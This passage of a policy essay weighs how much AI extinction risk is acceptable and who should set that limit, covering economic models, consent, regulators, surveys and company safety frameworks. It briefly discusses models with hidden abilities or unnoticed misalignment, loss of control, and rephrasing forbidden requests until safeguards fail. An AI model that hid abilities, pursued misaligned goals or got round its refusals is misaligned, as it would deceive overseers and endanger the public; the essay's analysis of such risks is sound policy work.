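In Jones's simple model, counting future generations does not change how much extinction risk is acceptable. Each future person would lose a life if humanity died out and gain a richer one if it survived, so adding more people multiplies the loss and the gain by the same amount.

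This result requires that people can become rich only by taking the gamble. If consumption would instead grow by 2% a year without AI and level off at ten times today's level, it would reach that level in about 115 years, and AI would only make people rich sooner. With log utility, someone who counts only the next 40 years would accept a risk of up to 23% in exchange for getting the wealth sooner. If humanity would otherwise last a million years with a constant population, someone who counts all those years equally would accept only about one in 63,000. Most of the disagreement about future generations therefore depends on whether AI offers them something they could not get more safely later.

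### Longer lives and the cost of delay

Jones found an exception to his cautious results. If AI also helps people live longer, even those whose utility function has high curvature may accept a large risk, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra money does.

Russell has accused technology executives of playing Russian roulette (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is more like a dangerous operation for a patient who will otherwise die. His case centres on longer life. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine improves enormously.

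He assumes that the average person has 40 years left and that a successful superintelligence would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The break-even formula works with years of life as well as money, so the acceptable risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If AI raised the remaining 40 years to only 60, the acceptable risk would be 33%. Both figures count only people who are alive now.

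They also give a year of life a thousand years from now the same value as next year. If people instead value each year 3% less than the one before, the 40 remaining years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 about 33, so the break-even risk falls from 97% to about 44%.

A government that can wait should not launch superintelligence just because launching now is better than never launching. Bostrom therefore asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk is 20% and a year of safety work would cut it by a tenth, to 18%. Waiting a year would then lower the risk by two percentage points. But in his model 2.5% of people die each year from other causes, so about 2% of people would die during the wait who would have survived an immediate launch (2.5% of 80%). The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give an optimal delay of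 only eight months.

Under these assumptions, launching becomes worthwhile once the risk has fallen to about 19%. If safety work removes half the risk each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk is about 3%, and if it removes 99% each year, until it is about 0.5%. So even with extraordinarily rapid progress in safety, the acceptable one-off risk of extinction in this model is 500,000 to five million times the risk Russell would accept in a year.

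The 2.5% also overstates the harm of a short delay. It comes from dividing one by the 40 years that the average person has left, as if everyone were equally likely to die next year. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. This is lower than 2.5% because most people are far from old. Using 0.8% in the same calculation lowers the launch point from 19% to about 6% when safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year. That considerably weakens the case for hurrying, though there is still a case for accepting some risk.

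Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it. He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work towards less scrupulous developers or become a permanent ban. He also says his models do not by themselves imply any particular policy.

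### The case against risking everything

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, starts with a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in a drawbridge that is starting to open. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse, and Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has even more reason for restraint, because eight billion lives are at stake and there is no reliable estimate of the risk.

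He accepts that some risks are too small to matter, such as a 10^−30 chance that a new model ends civilisation. He finds a one-in-a-million chance harder to dismiss, because it means 8,000 expected deaths from a single product. But he doesn't treat that figure as decisive, since multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms can lead to absurd results. If one counts the 10^16 people who might live on Earth in future, the same one-in-a-million chance means ten billion expected deaths. With the largest estimates of the future population, even a 10^−30 chance becomes intolerable, and nobody could justify ordinary activities such as crossing a road.

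In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the highest chance of extinction a person would accept their "Faust parameter". Häggström reports that Aaronson put his own at 2%, reasoning that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. A Faust parameter therefore makes sense only as a limit on the total risk from AI development across all companies.

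Häggström says only that his limit is far above 10^−30 and far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He concludes that the leading companies are acting impermissibly because they cannot offer meaningful guarantees. Someone who put the risk at one in a trillion could accept nearly all of his reasoning and still go ahead, so his conclusion depends mostly on his estimate and on his view that developers must prove their systems safe.

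The economics writer Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that exposing other people to a risk of death cannot settle the matter, since everyone who drives to work does so. This is a good objection to forbidding all such risks, which Häggström does not do. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, opposes betting everything, however good the bet. A gambler who stakes all his money on one favourable bet after another will eventually lose it all, even though each bet raises his expected winnings. Alexander allows exceptions for minute risks, such as a hypothetical one-in-100-billion chance that the first vaccination would create a pathogen that killed everybody.

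The strongest reply to Häggström is that delay also causes deaths. The taxi example leaves this out because the passengers lose only five minutes. In *Full speed ahead!*, he answers that Bostrom's calculation ignores future generations, and that most people, if asked, would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support the second claim. He also objects that nobody has asked the public for its consent.

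Counting future generations lowers the acceptable risk, but not necessarily to the levels Kent proposed. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the danger from AI against the danger that something else destroys humanity first, and finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should keep delaying AI while each year of safety work removes more risk than that year's other dangers add. Ord's figures imply an extinction risk of about 0.07% a year from dangers other than AI. If safety work removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, waiting stops being worthwhile when that risk reaches about 0.7%. If the only other dangers were natural ones, at one in a million per year, it would be worth waiting until the AI risk fell to one in 100,000. Both thresholds assume that a successful AI would end the other dangers, and without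 that assumption this argument gives no reason to hurry.

### What company leaders say the risk is

Whitworth reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity from AI at 25%, Elon Musk of xAI at 20% and Sundar Pichai of Google at 10%. These figures have no stated period, and catastrophic harm may include outcomes short of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists a much lower figure, below 0.01%, for Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist.

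Russell told Whitworth that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. That matches Russell's own limits if the risk is about 0.1% per year, or roughly 10% spread over a century. The table likewise compares yearly limits with 0.1%, and it compares one-off limits with the full 10%.

| Basis for the limit | Highest acceptable risk of extinction | How a 10% risk compares |
|---|---|---|
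| Kent, from radiation policy | 10^−15 per year | a trillion times too high |
| Same expected deaths as a meltdown | about 10^−13 per year | 8 billion times too high |
| British chemical-site line, extended | about 10^−12 per year | 800 million times too high |
| Russell | 10^−9 to 10^−8 per year | 100,000 to a million times too high |
| Compton, according to Buck | 3 in a million, once | about 33,000 times too high |
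| Aaronson | 2%, once | 5 times too high |
| Tenfold consumption, curvature of 2 | 13%, once | acceptable |
| Tenfold consumption, log utility | 28%, once | acceptable |
| Bostrom, 1,400-year lives | 97%, once | acceptable |

A leader who puts the risk at 25% could defend going ahead by assuming log utility or by hoping for much longer lives. If utility has a curvature of 2, no amount of wealth would justify that risk. In an interview for SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise*, Jones suggested that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

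But a leader who goes ahead doesn't necessarily find a 25% risk acceptable. One chief executive told Russell that any company that pulled out of the race would be replaced. A leader who believes this may think their own company adds almost nothing to the danger, which is the baseline problem again. None of the estimates shows how high the risk would have to be before a company stopped.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested an explicit limit. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes the group's example, a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month. Over a year, this cap would allow a total risk of about 11% from one company, or about 45% from five. The cap looks strict only when compared with the group's worked example of full-speed development, which has a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months.

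Even this cap could be hard to meet. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the risk nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a company's computing power, so the work takes about 17 months. Meeting Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year would require another 23 or 24 halvings. That would add nearly six years if each halving took equally long, which is optimistic because the easiest improvements usually come first. About 350 million people would die of other causes in that time at today's rate.

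## Who should set the threshold?

Delaying AI until it met Russell's limit could lead to many deaths, while going ahead sooner could expose eight billion people to a risk that almost none of them agreed to. Whoever makes this choice is deciding mostly for other people, so they need both good estimates and a right to decide.

### When may one person put another at risk?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His complaint concerns who chose to take the risk as well as how large it is.

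But a strict right never to face a risk from others would rule out driving and much of ordinary life. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson kept the right but allowed exceptions. He argued that a person may be put at risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly passes this test. Drivers endanger one another about equally and all get to travel, and even people who never drive benefit from ambulances and deliveries.

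Hansson's condition is stricter than a cost-benefit test because it applies to each person separately. Suppose AI adds one in 100,000 to everyone's yearly chance of dying, while new medicines from AI lower that chance by two in 100,000 for the six billion people who can get them. The medicines save 120,000 lives a year and AI causes 80,000 deaths, so AI passes a cost-benefit test. But the other two billion people suffer 20,000 of those deaths and get nothing in return. Under Hansson's condition, the developers would first have to get the medicines to them or compensate them in some other way.

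The condition is vague about how large the "system" is. People who live near a chemical plant may gain nothing from it, but they buy products from other plants that endanger other people. Almost any risk could pass if the system includes all of modern industry, but almost none could if it includes only one plant. AI would have trouble meeting the condition on either reading, because a handful of companies can endanger eight billion people who have no comparable way to endanger the companies. Sharing the benefits widely would help, but it would not make the risk mutual, and nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction.

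When a patient refuses an operation, the refusal affects mainly the patient. But if a risk to everyone required everyone's consent, one person's refusal would decide the matter for everybody else. If one person in a billion objected to an AI system, eight people could stop it, even for those who might die without the medicines it could provide. Hansson similarly argued in 2006 that informed consent does not carry over from medicine to public decisions, because giving every affected person a veto would lead to stalemate.

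Smaller communities can sometimes consent as a group. Swedish municipalities have a veto over nuclear waste stores, and in 2020 the council of Östhammar voted to accept one. Most of the danger from such a store is local, and people who strongly disagree can move, whereas nobody can move away from a risk of extinction. Regulators tend to be stricter where people can't leave. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet tighter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

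Billions of people can realistically consent only through someone entitled to speak for them, under rules they helped make and can change. Children and future generations cannot consent even in this way.

### The developers

Developers know the most about their own models. They see test results first, know how customers use the product, and can often withdraw it within hours. A regulator without this knowledge might forbid something harmless or miss something dangerous. But Koessler and colleagues point out that governments hold other essential information, such as how many groups want to carry out an attack and where society is vulnerable. Knowing how large a risk is also gives no one special insight into how much risk is acceptable.

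The main argument against letting developers set the threshold is that they profit from a risk that falls largely on others. Suppose an accident would do $10 trillion of damage and the company responsible is worth $1 trillion. Its shareholders can lose only a tenth of the damage, even if a court takes everything the company has. If they weigh only their own gains and losses, they will accept a probability of an accident ten times higher than they would if they had to pay for all the damage.

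Extinction is different, since the executives would die too. Their interests could still diverge from the public's if they expected to gain more. With the log utility used earlier, someone whose consumption would rise tenfold should accept a risk of up to 28%, while someone whose consumption would only double should accept up to about 10%. At a risk of 20%, the first person would want to go ahead and the second would not.

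The physicists who vouched for the safety of the new collider on Long Island had much less to gain than an AI company does. Kent still called it "obviously unsatisfactory" that the acceptable risk of a catastrophe depended on the personal standards of whichever scientists the laboratory chose to consult. He also argued that experts in the physics could not be relied on to understand its implications for risk, and that reassurance could look like public relations if no standard had been agreed beforehand.

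Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, public agencies define the acceptable risk and companies have to prove that they meet it. AI companies have largely done both for themselves, which Behrens and Özcan call "an inversion" of normal practice.

Some developers may not want to set the threshold themselves. Russell told NDTV that nearly all the leading chief executives admit the risk to humanity is enormous, and that in private they say they wish they could stop. One of them reportedly said that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would get governments to regulate. Nobody can check Russell's account of these private conversations, but it fits the companies' incentives. A company that adopts a strict limit alone may lose customers to its competitors, and that risk is much smaller if the limit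 binds all of them.

### National regulators

Russell wants governments to act before a disaster. At NDTV's AI summit in New Delhi in 2026, he appealed to them to examine the risks and "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". With separate limits, a government could settle on one for cyberattacks without first agreeing on one for extinction. Russell's own limit for extinction is at most a one in 100 million chance per year. Governments have often acted late. Behrens and Özcan give the example of American dams. Congress introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, after several had failed.

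Koessler and colleagues consider regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. Regulators get their powers from a legislature, which voters can replace. Regulators can also hold every company in the country to the same limit and demand to see its evidence. But checking a company's risk estimate takes a lot of expertise. Companies also have a reason to report low estimates, so Koessler and colleagues think regulators may need to produce their own.

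National borders are a harder problem because a catastrophe could kill foreigners, who have no vote in the country that sets the threshold. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so an American regulator who counted only American deaths would ignore about 23 of every 24 deaths in a worldwide catastrophe. If the regulator weighed only the American deaths against a fixed benefit to Americans, the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe would be about 24 times what it would be if every death counted.

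The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shows how a regulator can consult the public while keeping the final decision. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it set out to define how safe a reactor had to be. It held two workshops in 1981. The following year it published a draft, invited written comments and held four public meetings. It then tried out a revised policy for two years and adopted the final goals in 1986. The NRC kept the draft's 0.1% rule but narrowed the group over which it averaged the risk of cancer, from everyone within 50 miles of a plant to people within ten miles, who face more of the danger.

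The public could therefore criticise the number but did not choose it. People who attend such meetings are also rarely typical of the population. The process took more than five years, which is tolerable for reactors that run for decades but very slow for AI, where companies release new models every few months. A regulator could avoid some of this delay by consulting on the limit, which need not change with each model, and leaving the tests to be updated separately.

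### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a way to make up for governments' lack of expertise. The government would decide which outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for automated cars, and license private regulators to compete to find the best ways of achieving them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The government would check the regulators' results and could revoke the licence of any that fell short.

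A private regulator could pay engineers more than a government can and would have a commercial reason to develop better tests. It could also hold licences in several countries, so companies wouldn't have to follow different rules in each one. Under the plan, the government would still decide how much risk is acceptable, and the private regulator would take on only the work of meeting that limit.

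Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by monitoring outcomes. That could work for car accidents, which are frequent enough to count, but not for rare catastrophes. If the government's limit were a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year and a regulator allowed one in 1,000, there would still be a 99% chance of no catastrophe in ten years.

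How the government pays private regulators matters too. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled such a market with game theory. They found that rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour could leave them little reason to improve, because companies would adjust to how closely the regulators were looking. They recommended paying regulators by default and withholding payment from those that missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. But this also requires the government to find out what the regulators missed.

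### Votes and citizens' assemblies

Austria held a referendum in 1978 on whether to open a completed nuclear power station. 50.5% of voters rejected it, and it never opened. A referendum gives a decision strong authority, but voters can only answer yes or no, and it is hard to imagine a campaign over whether a limit should be one in a million or one in ten million. The result also didn't bind neighboring countries. Czechoslovakia later began building a nuclear power station at Temelín, near Austria, and it has been running since the early 2000s despite Austrian protests.

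In a citizens' assembly, a smaller group of ordinary people studies a question before answering it. South Korea convened one in 2017 to decide whether to finish two partly built reactors. After hearing from both sides, just under 60% of the 471 citizens voted to finish the reactors, and the government accepted the result. An assembly could learn what a one-in-a-million risk means and discuss which harms matter most, so it is better suited than a referendum to choosing a threshold.

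Its answer may depend heavily on whom it hears from. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk. Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after the event. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range in about an hour.

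The change in the median exaggerates the effect, since 61% of the audience gave the same answer both times and the average rose by only about six percentage points. But nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Most members of an assembly would also be new to the subject. The audience had chosen to attend and was unusually worried from the start compared with AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. An assembly chosen by lot would avoid that bias, but someone would still have to choose its speakers.

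### Asking people how much risk they accept

Surveys are cheaper than assemblies and can cover far more people. But surveys that ask people for the highest chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept are hard to find, and most available surveys measure something slightly different.

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians in which 94% expected AI to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk in commercial flying at one in 30 million and, drawing on expert forecasts, estimates that the risk from AI is 4,000 times higher. The respondents endorsed a familiar standard, which is easier than choosing a number, but applying it to AI requires a unit, and they could have meant the risk per person per year or the risk per use. If each person's yearly chance of dying from AI were one in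 30 million, about 270 people would die each year. If each use of a system had a one in 30 million chance of causing a death, and people used it a billion times a day, about 12,000 people would die each year.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) comes closer to measuring tolerance. The institute surveyed American national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Most put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe "at or above" the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. That category groups people who would still go ahead, because their estimate equals their tolerance, with people who would not. The answer also depends on both how large people think the risk is and how much risk they would accept,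 so two people could give the same answer with very different limits in mind.

The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* describes a poll in which 64% of American adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. "Proven safe" might mean no risk at all to one respondent and as safe as a car to another. The poll therefore shows that many people want to slow down, but not how safe AI would have to be to satisfy them.

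Fear of a catastrophe is also a poor measure of how much risk people will tolerate. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, of whom 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters who thought extinction likely but did not name AI may doubt that politicians can prevent it, or may not have believed their own answer enough to act on it. The title suggests instead that they are willing to accept extinction.

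People also struggle to express how much a larger harm matters to them. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked how much people would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People whose answers barely change when the harm grows 100-fold are unlikely to distinguish reliably between a one-in-a-million and a one-in-100-million chance of extinction.

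Survey answers are therefore too unreliable to set the number, but they could help with comparisons. A pollster could ask whether a one-in-1,000 chance of 100 deaths is better or worse than a one-in-100,000 chance of 10,000 deaths. Both come to 0.1 expected deaths, so the answer would show how much extra weight people give to large disasters. The British and Dutch limits for chemical sites differ in this weight. Questions about policy need similar care. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters, set out to ask about competing approaches to regulation together with their drawbacks, because pollsters had rarely done so.

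### An international body

Many people would prefer not to leave managing AI risks to their own government. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts who should manage the risks from advanced AI. More than half of each group chose treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations. About 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose technology companies. Voters were warier of national governments than experts were.

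This support for a world regulator is weaker than it appears, because the most popular answer combined treaties, which can bind governments, with charities and campaign groups, which can't. The experts who answered were also a small part of the 8,000 the researchers contacted. Still, an international body could set a single limit for the whole industry and divide it among countries, which no national regulator can do.

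The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the obvious model for an international body to set the threshold, leaves specific risk thresholds to national authorities, and many of its standards are not legally binding, according to Behrens and Özcan. As a result, the American and French limits for damage to a reactor core differ by a factor of ten. This is tolerable for reactors because a country that chooses a lax limit bears much of the danger itself. With AI, the most lenient country could determine the risk for everyone. If ten countries each held their developers to a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of extinction and an eleventh allowed one in 10,000, the total yearly risk would be almost exactly one in 10,000.

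An agreement could reduce the risk without every country's signature, since only a few countries have leading AI developers. But if those few negotiated it alone, most of the people at risk would have no say, and the countries making the decision would be the ones collecting most of the profits. A body with wider membership would be fairer but probably slower, and many of its delegates would represent unelected governments.

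### A panel, and how it would vote

Experts seem reluctant to trust any one of these candidates. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in August 2025, was the first survey on the subject. In autumn 2024, the researchers invited 379 people, most of them from a network of policy experts run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Of these, 166 responded, although many skipped some of the questions. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), including five about who should set thresholds.

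| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement about companies alone received the lowest score in the survey. Participants disagreed much more mildly with leaving the decision to governments. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54), and they may have had interests of their own. About a quarter of those who stated their sector were academics, and participants overall rated input from academic and research institutions highest (1.43) and input from the public lowest (0.66). Some participants argued that the public, including the people most at risk, often lacks the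 technical knowledge to contribute much.

Some participants doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool, given how hard AI risks are to measure, though the survey did not ask about this directly. On average, participants were exactly neutral about whether a company should be strictly forbidden from releasing a system that exceeds a risk threshold. Participants from private companies were less supportive than the rest of a company notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33).

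The researchers supplemented the survey with a public consultation on the OECD's website, where anyone could answer six open questions. Only 45 people responded, including Yoshua Bengio and several researchers who had published on thresholds, so their answers are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. Twelve of the 45 stressed the need for expert assessment, and eight stressed the need for public consultation.

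A panel sounds fair partly because it includes everyone, but the limit it sets depends on how its members settle their differences, which the survey didn't cover. Suppose five members propose yearly limits on some catastrophe of one in a billion, one in ten million, one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in 100. If any member can veto a limit looser than their own, the panel ends up with one in a billion. If it takes the middle proposal, the limit is one in a million, and if it takes the average, about one in 500. The same five proposals can therefore produce limits that differ by a factor of two million.

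Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the most lenient member asked for one in ten instead of one in 100, the average would rise to about one in 50, while the middle proposal would still be one in a million. A government that wanted a panel to set the threshold would therefore have to choose the voting rule before anyone knew the proposals. Otherwise, members would argue for whichever rule gave them the number they wanted.

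## What companies, laws and researchers have specified for AI so far

No AI company or government appears to have set a limit on the probability that an AI system will cause a catastrophe. Some have specified how many deaths or how much damage would count as a catastrophe, and most companies have listed abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. Companies and legislators have usually used a word such as "acceptable" or "material" instead of a probability.

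In May 2024, 16 companies jointly promised at a summit in Seoul that each would publish the thresholds at which severe risks from its models, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a company could define its thresholds by estimates of risk, a model's abilities, its safeguards or the setting in which people use it. The main condition was that someone should be able to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. A company could therefore keep the promise without deciding what probability of disaster was acceptable.

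### Twelve company frameworks

By late 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and six others had promised one but not published it. In December, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, scored all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company one of seven scores per criterion, from 0% if its framework didn't mention the matter to 100% if they could not ask for more, and marked down phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

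The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The scores for risk tolerance were even lower. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. A company could earn credit for describing the most harm it would accept, expressing this as a probability and a severity, asking outsiders for guidance, and justifying any departure from the norms of other industries.

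Meta did best, mainly because it described the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI set its figures at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but it did not specify a tolerance for losing control of an AI. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm". It also declined to attach acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned AI because it considered them exploratory.

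No company combined a severity with a probability, and none scored more than 10% on that criterion. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, is compatible with accepting a one-in-a-million chance per year of an event that kills 2,000 people, which is 0.002 expected deaths per year, and also with accepting a 1% chance per year, which is 20 expected deaths.

xAI's framework of August 2025 does contain a number that resembles a probability. The company would release a system only if the system answered fewer than one in 20 restricted requests in tests. This limits how often the safeguards fail, not how often people come to harm. If the failures were independent, someone who rephrased a forbidden request 20 times would still have a 64% chance of getting an answer.

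The exact scores deserve some caution. SaferAI measured the companies against a standard its own staff had designed, and it had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies promised, not whether the promises were wise or kept. They ranked Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which assesses more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. But the absence of a stated probability doesn't depend on how assessors weight the criteria, and readers can check it in the documents.

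### From a tolerance to safeguards, and back again

The standard SaferAI used comes from Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They want a developer to begin by setting a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability multiplied by a severity per unit of time. If the severity is hard to measure, the developer can describe a scenario in words and give only the probability as a number.

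The developer then chooses two kinds of measurement. A *key risk indicator* measures how dangerous the model is, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks. A *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work, such as how often they stop a forbidden request. A risk model connects the two, and Campos and colleagues suggest building it partly from expert surveys. Respondents might say which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points.

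Any two of the three quantities determine the third. Suppose a model without safeguards would have a 5% chance per year of causing some disaster, and the developer will tolerate only 0.1%. The safeguards then have to prevent 98% of the disasters otherwise expected. If the developer can only show that they prevent 90%, it has to limit the model's abilities so that the risk without safeguards is no more than 1%. Campos and colleagues expect the second case to be more common, because developers have few ways to reduce the most serious risks.

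Conversely, a company that releases the 5% model with safeguards that prevent 90% of disasters accepts a risk of 0.5% per year, whatever limit its framework sets. An outsider could calculate this risk from the company's risk model and the measured strength of its safeguards. But Stelling and colleagues found no company that published probabilities for its risk models or showed that its safeguards were good enough for its own thresholds, so the public cannot do the calculation.

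Campos and colleagues illustrate the format of a stated risk tolerance with "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. As an actual limit, this would be very loose. At 10% per year, such an attack would be more likely than not within seven years. If the limit applied separately to 20 models with independent risks, the chance of at least one attack in the first year could reach 88%. The American aviation limit, which Campos and colleagues also cite, works out at one catastrophic failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

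### Anthropic's verbal ratings

Anthropic has changed its wording on acceptable risk more than once without adding a probability. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 repeated a promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The version rewritten in February 2026 recommends what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low".

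The rewritten policy also weakened what Anthropic had committed to do if the risk was too high. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. GovAI, the research centre where Koessler and his colleagues worked, nevertheless judged in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. This is a fair point about honesty, but it also means that the old commitment was a poor guide to how much risk Anthropic would accept.

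Anthropic has replaced the pledge with regular reports on the risks from its models. The main claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) use words rather than numbers. The company argues that its models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden abilities and "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did have such misalignment, the company says its precautions would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

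People understand such words very differently, so some professions have assigned numbers to them. American intelligence analysts use "unlikely" for a probability of 20–45%, "very unlikely" for 5–20% and "likely" for 55–80%. Suppose that a catastrophe requires hidden abilities, misalignment and a failure of the precautions, that these are independent, and that "somewhat likely" means the same as "likely". The lowest probability that fits the words is then

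0.20 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.002,

or 0.2%, and the highest is

0.45 × 0.20 × (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.04,

or 4%. Anthropic may well mean something much smaller by the same words. But a reader who used the intelligence scale could put the risk on either side of Aaronson's limit of 2% without disagreeing with anything in the three claims.

Outsiders have begun to check these reports. Anthropic says that since April the trust that oversees the company has been able to request an external review. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, a group that tests AI models, questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Two reviewers can agree that a risk is "low" even if one means 1% and the other one in 100,000.

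Anthropic's latest large safety decision also came without a number. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in a blog post that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company wanted better protection against the theft of its models and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The decision resembles the British duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable more than a limit on risk. It gives a rough idea of how much time Anthropic would give up for a precaution, but doesn't show how much risk the company would accept in January.

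Amodei also proposed letting regulators block the training or release of models whose risks they consider unacceptable. The regulators would have to decide what "unacceptable" meant.

### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. The company had committed to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach that level.

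On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking abilities were Critical, and it paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. Two days later, OpenAI began to release Astra. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers may use the model's full hacking abilities.

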